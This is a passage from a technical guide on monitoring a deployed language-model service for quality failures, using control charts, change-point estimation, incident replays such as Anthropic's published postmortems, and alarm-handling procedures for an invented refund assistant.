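Suppose the retailer leaves out eight types in turn and the monitor detects every one. Even if new types came at random from the same population as those eight, the share of that population that the monitor can detect might be as low as 69%, again at 95% confidence.

New types also probably differ systematically from the eight on the list. Those eight are there because somebody noticed them, and failures that people notice are probably easier for a monitor to detect. The designers also know about the type they leave out. They may have started logging the currency field after an earlier currency error, and the monitor still has that field when the examples of the error are set aside.

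Success may also depend on how closely the failure type left out resembles the others. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* found that training on other subjects could improve a monitor, but the most similar subject helped most. Škvára and colleagues found that performance measures were uninformative when the anomalies used to choose a detector differed statistically from those it later had to find. Fomin warns that good results on unseen datasets do not guarantee detection of new attack families or of attackers who adapt to the classifier.

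A poor result is easier to interpret. If the monitor misses wrongful refusals when the retailer leaves them out, the retailer has found a blind spot and can add a check for them.

### Replaying past incidents

Past incidents have the advantage that nobody designed them as tests. To replay one, the operator can:

1. Collect the logs from before, during and after the incident.
2. Set the monitor's thresholds using only data from before it.
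3. Feed in the rest of the logs in order, and compare the time of the first alarm with the time people noticed the problem.
4. Replay several normal weeks with the same thresholds to count false alarms.

Madabhushi and colleagues tested their monitor on three incidents at Prime Video. In two, it flagged every service named in the incident report, three minutes before the first alarm went off at the time. It missed the third, in which a new feature in one service disrupted an unrelated service too far away in the network for the monitor to connect the two.

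The monitor also flagged services that no incident report mentioned. One alarm coincided with a software release that had changed traffic patterns. Another came from a service that was simply sending viewers back to the home page after a live event. Three incidents are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the one the monitor missed revealed a specific limitation.

Two reports by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, describe six faults in enough detail for a similar exercise on paper. The reports explain how the company found each fault but do not include the logs, so the judgements below about which other monitors could have caught the faults are inferences made in hindsight.

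### Three server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three faults that overlapped in time:

| Fault | What happened | Start | First fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 5 August | 4 September |
| Stray characters | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts, and some code contained obvious syntax errors | 25 August | 2 September |
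| Compiler fault | The software that selects the next token sometimes excluded the most probable one | Late August | 4 September |

The misrouting initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed traffic began to increase this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

The company first received user complaints in early August, but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August because the complaints persisted and became more frequent. User reports also led it to notice later that the compiler fault had probably affected one older model, Opus 3.

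Anthropic says its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It says it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each fault also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

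#### How dilution hid the misrouting

The report does not say how much the misrouting increased errors. Suppose the normal error rate was 4%, as for the refund assistant, and misrouting doubled it to 8% for the affected requests. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall error rate is

4% + 0.8% × 4 percentage points = 4.032%

The sample-size formula for a single test, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, then gives the following numbers:

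| Outputs that people grade | Error rate | Graded outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 4.032% | 2.3 million |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted | 4.64% | 6,000 |
| Only misrouted requests on the affected servers | 8% | 190 |

At 500 graded outputs a day, grading 2.3 million outputs would take over 12 years. Ordinary changes in the mix of questions could also easily move the error rate by more than 0.032 points. Grading 6,000 outputs would take 12 days, but the 16% applied only to the worst hour. The refund assistant receives about 4,200 requests in an average hour, so even grading its output for every one of them would fall short of 6,000.

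Grading each server pool separately would avoid the dilution, but the operator would have to draw a separate sample from each pool, because a random sample of 500 outputs would include only about four misrouted requests. The operator also does not know which pool will fail, so every pool has to be sampled. If the 5% chance of a false alarm is divided equally among 20 pools, each pool needs about 380 graded outputs, for a total of 7,600.

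A rule might have detected the misrouting without any grading. Software could compare each request's length with the type of server that handled it, and raise an alarm if a short request reached a server reserved for long ones. On a service the size of the refund assistant, misrouting 0.8% of requests would produce about 800 violations on the first day. Engineers could have written this rule without knowing what might cause misrouting, as long as they knew where requests should go.

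#### Stray characters and the missing token

A rule comparing the scripts of the request and the reply would probably have caught the stray characters, provided it checked every character and not just the reply's main script. If the refund assistant normally breaks this soft rule about 100 times a day and the control limit is 130, a fault would be visible once it affected about 0.03% of requests. The rule would miss the syntax errors, but a parser could find those. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

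The compiler fault would have been harder to catch. To save time, the software used an approximate search for the most probable tokens, but the search sometimes returned completely wrong results. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers removed the workaround in August.

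One possible monitor would run an exact search for a sample of live requests and raise an alarm if the approximate search had excluded the most probable token. If the fault affected one token in 10,000, checking 30,000 tokens would give a 95% chance of finding it. The check would have to use the live servers' own calculations, because the fault depended on their operating conditions and could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. Fixed test prompts could have missed the fault for the same reason.

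### Three product changes in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced complaints about its coding assistant to three changes the company had made. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. At first, the complaints were again hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

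#### A lower default reasoning effort

On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits sometimes made the program appear frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks, which the company considered a reasonable trade-off. Users then complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

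An anomaly monitor would probably have added little. Charts of response time and reasoning length would have shown an immediate change, but everyone involved expected that. The number of users who switched back to high effort would also have been weak evidence, since most kept the new default. A better test would have been to give medium effort to a random half of users and compare how often each group had to correct or redo the assistant's work.

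#### The bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning

On 26 March, the company released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

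The bug passed several code reviews and automated tests. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Finding the cause took over a week, and the company released a fix on 10 April.

The bug also caused cache misses. The cache stores the earlier part of a conversation so that the model does not have to process it again, but deleting reasoning changed that part, so the stored version no longer matched. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

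A chart of cache misses might therefore have shown the bug. Suppose 10% of requests normally miss the cache, and 5% of requests come from sessions with the bug. If all of those now miss, the rate rises from 10% to 14.5% overall and from 10% to 100% in the affected sessions. Engineers could not easily have dismissed the rise as intended, because the change was supposed to affect only requests that would have missed the cache anyway. A rule could have checked for the bug more directly by requiring that any reasoning included in one request of an active session also appear in the next.

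The company later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code changes. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the report gives no false-alarm rate on sound code.

#### An instruction to write less

On 16 April, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt to measure their effects on a broader set of evaluations than the original tests. One evaluation showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed it on 20 April.

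A chart of answer length would have shown only the intended change, and shorter answers could still satisfy every format rule, so detecting the harm required a measure of quality. The instruction applied to every request, so unaffected requests did not dilute the harm. If a similar change raised the refund assistant's error rate from 4% to 7%, about 320 graded outputs would be enough to detect it, which is less than a day's work for the graders.

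Programming tasks are harder to grade, and a test needs about 1,100 of them to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, even if the operator knows the original rate exactly.

### When a monitor can detect a new failure

A monitor can find a new failure only if the failure moves its signal beyond normal variation. Suppose the signal is a daily average over *n* cases, and a fault affects a share *q* of them and changes their values by *s* on average. For a control chart with three-sigma limits, a fault has about an even chance of raising an alarm on a given day if

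*qs* = 3√(*σ*²/*n* + *τ*²)

where *σ* is the normal standard deviation of single cases and *τ* that of the true average from day to day. A larger *qs* makes an alarm more likely.

For 500 graded outputs and a 4% error rate, the right-hand side is at least 2.6 percentage points. If misrouting doubled the error rate on the affected requests, the average would move by only 0.032 points at first and 0.64 points at its peak. For the rule about request length and server type, *s* is 100 points because every misrouted request breaks it. Normal variation is close to zero, so a *q* of 0.8% would be enough.

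Grading more outputs does not help if *τ* is too large, or if *s* is zero because the failure does not affect the signal. An operator can estimate *σ* and *τ* from the reference period, but nobody can measure *q* or *s* for a failure that has not happened yet.

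## Responding to an alarm

After an alarm, the operator has to find out whether anything is wrong, and why. A sensible order is:

1. Check that the alarm does not come from a logging or measurement fault.
2. Estimate when the change began.
3. Find out whether the mix of cases changed or the system began to handle similar cases differently.
4. Compare the start date with deployments and other changes.
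5. Read the flagged cases and look for a new failure mode.
6. Choose a lasting remedy, and decide whether the reference period still applies.
7. Record the outcome, even if the alarm was false.

If the possible harm is serious, the operator should limit it straight after the first step, without waiting for a diagnosis.

### Checking the measurement

The quickest check is to compare the signal with a second record of the same events. If the refund assistant's log shows 3,000 escalations but the staff's ticket system received 2,000, the log may be counting retries as new requests. Comparing the total number of requests also matters, because missing records can change the rate. If the log lost half of the requests that were not escalated, the usual 2,000 escalations would appear as 3.9% of 51,000 requests instead of 2% of 100,000.

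A change in grading can also cause an alarm. Suppose the graded error rate rises from 4% to 7% in the week a new team of graders takes over. The operator can mix 200 answers that earlier graders accepted into the new team's batch without telling them. If the new team rejects about six of these (3%), a stricter standard could explain the whole rise.

The operator still needs to fix a measurement fault, because the monitor may miss real failures in the meantime. The operator should also check whether the assistant reads the faulty data. An empty currency field is a nuisance if it appears only in the log, but it can cause wrong refunds if it appears in the assistant's input.

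### Estimating when the change began

The CUSUM, the running sum described earlier, gives an estimate of when the change began without further work. The change probably began just after the last time the sum was zero.

*Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) shows where this rule comes from. For each observation, calculate the logarithm of

probability if the fault is present / probability if all is normal

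and add up the results. The total tends to fall before the change and rise after it, so the most likely start is just after its lowest point. The CUSUM measures how far the total has risen above its lowest point so far, and it is therefore zero whenever the total reaches a new low. This makes the last zero the most likely date, provided the fault has the size for which the operator designed the chart.

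Faults seldom have exactly that size. The alternative is maximum likelihood, which tries every possible start date, estimates the size of the change for each, and chooses the date that makes the data most probable. Emura and Ho (2016), in *A decision theoretic approach to change point estimation*, compared the two methods on simulated batches of 50 items with a normal error rate of 10%. They designed the chart to detect a rise to 13%, with a false alarm every 370 batches on average. The typical errors (the square root of the average squared error) were as follows:

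| Error rate after the change | Last zero, error in batches | Maximum likelihood, error in batches |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 76 | 78 |
| 13% | 7.8 | 15 |
| 20% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 5.2 | 0.7 |

The last batch at which the CUSUM sum was zero gives an estimate of when the change began. For large changes, this estimate tends to be a few batches too early, because ordinary variation has often lifted the sum above zero before the change begins. Pignatiello and Samuel recommend maximum likelihood over the estimates built into CUSUM and EWMA charts. In simulations by Emura and Ho, however, maximum likelihood was more accurate than the last zero only when the error rate rose to about 16% or more. They therefore average the two estimates and give the last zero more weight when the change seems close to the size the chart was designed to detect.

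They also applied the methods to records of defective beads from a jewellery manufacturer. The alarm came at batch 53. The last zero was at batch 43, maximum likelihood gave batch 50, and the combined estimate was 49, with a 95% interval from 41 to 53. An interval is more useful than a single date when the operator is listing possible causes, but it is least reliable for small changes. In the simulations, the intervals contained the true date 98% of the time after a rise to 20%, but only 63% after a rise to 13%.

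In the invented fault plotted earlier, the escalation rate rose on day 3. The CUSUM was last at zero on day 2, which correctly puts the first faulty day at day 3, and maximum likelihood gives the same day. But day 2 fits the data almost as well, and days 1, 4 and 5 are each about a quarter to a third as likely as day 3, so the operator should look at everything that changed over those five days.

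Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct a confidence interval for the start date of a change that works with any detector. They test each possible start date against the data up to the alarm and keep the dates that the test does not reject. The coverage guarantee applies only if the alarm is genuine. They prove that an unconditional guarantee is impossible for a monitor that is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, because after a false alarm no past date is correct. The method requires knowing how the signal normally behaves, or making an additional assumption about it. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, remove this requirement.

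The start date also helps to estimate the size of the change. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) estimates it using only the observations since the CUSUM was last zero. In the invented fault, those seven days average 2.15%. Such estimates tend to be too high for small changes, because an alarm is more likely when chance has exaggerated the change. In the simulations by Emura and Ho, the estimate averaged about 16% when the true error rate was 13%.

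### Separating a change of mix from a change within groups

An overall rate can rise although nothing has become worse. Suppose the refund assistant handles simple requests and disputed ones, and a botched delivery leads to many more disputes:

| | Share before | Share after | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 90% | 75% | 3% | 3% |
| Disputed requests | 10% | 25% | 13% | 13% |
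| All requests | 100% | 100% | 4% | 5.5% |

The assistant is as accurate as before on both kinds of request, but the overall error rate has risen by 1.5 percentage points. In general, the change in the overall rate is the sum of two parts:

- mix: for each group, (new share − old share) × average of the old and new error rates
- within groups: for each group, (new error rate − old error rate) × average of the old and new shares

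If the error rate on simple requests had also risen to 4%, the overall rate would be 6.25%. About 1.4 points of the 2.25-point increase would come from the change in the mix of requests, and 0.8 from the higher error rate on simple requests.

A change in the mix of requests can also hide a fault. If disputes fell to 5% of requests while the error rate rose to 3.4% on simple requests and 14% on disputes, the overall error rate would still drop slightly, to 3.9%.

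The operator can estimate the effect of the change in mix on the first day, because the logs show each group's share of all requests. Applying the old error rates to the new shares gives a predicted overall error rate of 5.5%. If the graded rate is close to that, the mix explains most of the change. Measuring the error rates within groups takes longer, because a normal day's sample contains only about 50 disputed requests, which leaves their error rate uncertain by about nine points either way.

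A change of mix can still be harmful. In the table, 1,500 more customers a day get a wrong answer. Sending more disputes to staff might be the remedy. A change within groups instead suggests a fault in the model, its data or its instructions. The split between the two kinds of change also depends on how the groups are defined. If furniture disputes are harder than shoe disputes but both are in one group, an increase in the share of furniture disputes will look like worse performance within that group.

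### Linking the start date to a cause

The next step is to list changes to model versions, prompts, policy texts, data fields and upstream software around the start date, along with events such as promotions, holidays and delivery problems. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies, calls this information "context", meaning anything about the system beyond the model's inputs, predictions and correct answers. The survey divides context into the natural system, the world that generates the data, and the technical system, which processes the data and uses the predictions.

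An invented case in the survey shows how context leads from an alarm to a cause. An online shop predicts which customers are likely to leave and sends them offers. One week, the number of offers rises by 22%, and correct answers will not be available for a month. The team proceeds as follows:

1. It checks the model, which was retrained successfully four days earlier, and sees that the recorded activity of customers has fallen.
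2. It looks for an outside cause. Customers' ages have not changed and there was no public holiday. A competitor's campaign would probably affect some groups more than others, but activity has fallen in all of them.
3. It traces the activity figure back to the table that supplies it, and finds a message announcing that new tracking software records the length of visits in a different field.
4. It discovers that the old field is now empty for about 35% of events, and that the shop's software discards those visits.
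5. It repeats the calculation with data from before the software change, and the number of offers returns to normal.

The fifth step matters most, because a matching date is weak evidence when a service changes often. If the retailer releases one change a day, a five-day interval contains five possible causes, even if none of them is responsible. The operator can run the same recorded requests with and without each change and compare the answers.

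Responding to an alarm is much faster if the relevant information is already in one place. According to the survey, monitoring decisions often exist only in chat messages or personal notes. Few studies in the survey help with this. Four use notices of upstream changes, and three trace data back through the steps that produced it. Some teams ask business staff in advance which events might disturb the data and what each would look like. The resulting list gives engineers explanations to check and lets them suppress alarms about events known to be harmless.

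### Finding a new failure mode among flagged cases

Sometimes no known change explains the alarm. The operator then has to read the flagged cases and find out what they have in common. For the refund assistant, this could work as follows:

1. Have people confirm which flagged answers are wrong.
2. Write one sentence on what went wrong in each, with a language model doing the first draft.
3. Group the sentences by cause.
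4. Have people read examples from each group, name it and write a definition. If two people often disagree about which cases belong, the definition is too vague.
5. Turn each group into a rule if the fault is exact, or train a classifier if it is not, and test the result on cases that played no part in defining the group.

A group called "applies the furniture return fee to small items" could become a rule that compares the fee with the product category, but a group called "sounds as if it promises a refund" would need a classifier.

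Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, automated most of this process for robots and driving. One model explained each recorded failure from a series of images. A second model sorted the explanations into categories several times, using differently worded instructions each time, and merged the results. It then assigned each failure to a category and set aside any that fitted none.

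The first test of the method used kitchen robots, for which experts had already defined eight types of failure. The method's categories covered all eight, as judged by a language model. The explanations of individual failures were less reliable, agreeing with the experts' in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones, again according to a language model. A standard method that grouped the same explanations by their wording did worse. One of its groups had keywords such as "bread", "slice" and "toaster", which describe the scene rather than the cause of the failure.

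Gupta and colleagues then gave the categories to a language model that watched for imminent failures in dashcam videos and in an indoor robot's camera images. The table shows its F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of failures caught:

| Test | Without categories | With categories | Classifier trained on labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crashes, familiar collection | 54% | 71% | 65% |
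| Car crashes, different collection | 70% | 78% | 25% |
| Indoor robot, familiar setting | 67% | 77% | 79% |
| Indoor robot, different building | 41% | 50% | 22% |

The categories also showed where the indoor robot needed more training. Adding 40,000 examples from places that resembled its known failures cut its failure rate from 46% to 18%, while adding the same number of examples collected evenly cut it only to 34%.

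The improvement in unfamiliar settings suggests that named categories are useful beyond the logs they came from. But the method started with recordings already known to show failures or near misses, whereas most flagged cases on a live service may be harmless. The categories also largely matched types that experts had already described, so the study provides limited evidence about new types of failure. Gupta and colleagues warn that the models can produce plausible but incorrect explanations, which is a good reason to have people check the groups.

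#### When engineers cannot read the conversations

Privacy rules may block the access needed to group cases, as Anthropic's engineers found during the server faults of 2025. NIST advises operators to collect cases from live use for testing and monitoring, while following their own policies and requirements such as informed consent.

Suppose a fault affects 800 of the refund assistant's requests a day, and 1% of customers have agreed to let engineers read their conversations. Engineers can then read about eight affected conversations a day, but they first have to find them among the 1,000 they are allowed to read. Reading the conversations that customers report is quicker, but misses faults that customers do not notice.

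The operator can reduce the delay by logging details that do not reveal what customers wrote, such as the server, software version, language and length of each request. It can also remove names and order numbers automatically, ask for permission when a customer complains, and agree in advance who may approve access in an emergency.

### Choosing what to do

The main choices differ in how much harm they prevent and how much useful service they interrupt:

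| Action | When it suits the refund assistant | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Errors are minor and customers can check the answer | Wrong answers continue, and customers may ignore the warning |
| Send cases to human review | The fault affects a group that software can recognise | Sending staff 1,000 Portuguese requests a day adds half to their normal workload |
| Roll back | The change began with a release, and the old version still works | It also removes any improvements in the release, and a supplier may have withdrawn the old model |
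| Stop | Errors are costly or hard to reverse | Staff who normally handle 2,000 requests a day cannot take on 100,000 |

Stopping one function is often enough. The assistant can continue to answer questions while the retailer holds all refunds above £200 for approval.

The operator does not have to be certain that an alarm is real. A temporary measure is worth taking if

probability that the alarm is real × harm it would prevent > cost of the measure

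If 30% of similar alarms have been real, and holding large refunds for a day would prevent a £20,000 loss when the alarm is real, the expected benefit is £6,000. This justifies a measure that costs £2,000, but not a shutdown that costs £50,000.

NIST's Playbook asks operators to define their actions after an alert in advance. It lists five possibilities under item 2.5 of its *Measure* section:

- alerting other people responsible for the system before acting
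- asking for human review of the action afterwards
- telling users and others affected that the system is operating outside the limits within which it is valid
- tracking errors that may have spread to other systems, and reducing their effects
- logging the actions taken

The list does not include rolling back or stopping, and NIST does not indicate which action suits which alert. Tracking the spread of errors is easy to forget. If the assistant approved wrong refunds for three days, repairing it does not recover the money or correct the accounts. The estimated start date of the fault determines how far back the retailer has to look for wrong refunds. The Playbook also recommends practising incident response and checking that the people who review outputs have clear responsibilities and training.

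### When to reset the reference period

After a repair, the signal should return to its old level, so the old reference period still applies. The operator should reset the reference period only if the cause of the change is known, the new level is acceptable and the change is expected to last. The arrival of Portuguese customers meets these conditions if graded samples show that the assistant answers them well. An unexplained rise in escalations does not, even if it has lasted for a month and everyone is used to it.

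Resetting the limits by habit hides slow deterioration. Suppose the escalation rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a month, and every month the operator calculates new limits from the previous month's data. Each month's rate is less than half a standard deviation above its reference. The chart raises about two alarms a year instead of one, and both look like ordinary false alarms. After a year, the rate is 2.6%, and staff receive 600 more requests a day. With the original limit of 2.33%, the chart would probably have raised an alarm within four months.

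The operator can keep the original reference on a second chart, or set a fixed limit that no reset can change, such as a graded error rate of 5%. It also helps to require a written reason for each reset and approval from someone who does not have to deal with the alarms.

### Recording dismissed alarms

Staff tend to document real failures but close false alarms without comment, which makes it impossible to calculate precision later. The record of every alarm should include the signal, its value and limit, what staff checked, the verdict and the reason for it. "Unexplained" should be a separate verdict, because failing to find a cause does not show that there was none.

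Suppose the retailer had 60 alarms in three months, of which 12 were real, 33 were false and 15 remain unexplained. Precision is then between 12/60 and 27/60, or 20% to 45%. Alarms with the same cause should count as one, because one long fault could otherwise make a poor monitor look precise.

A second person should re-examine some of the dismissed alarms a few weeks later, when complaints and reversed refunds have arrived. If three of ten were real, staff are dismissing alarms too readily. Staff can also use the reasons for false alarms to improve the forecast. If 20 of the 33 false alarms came from promotions, adding the promotion calendar to the forecast would remove most of them without loosening the limits for other days.
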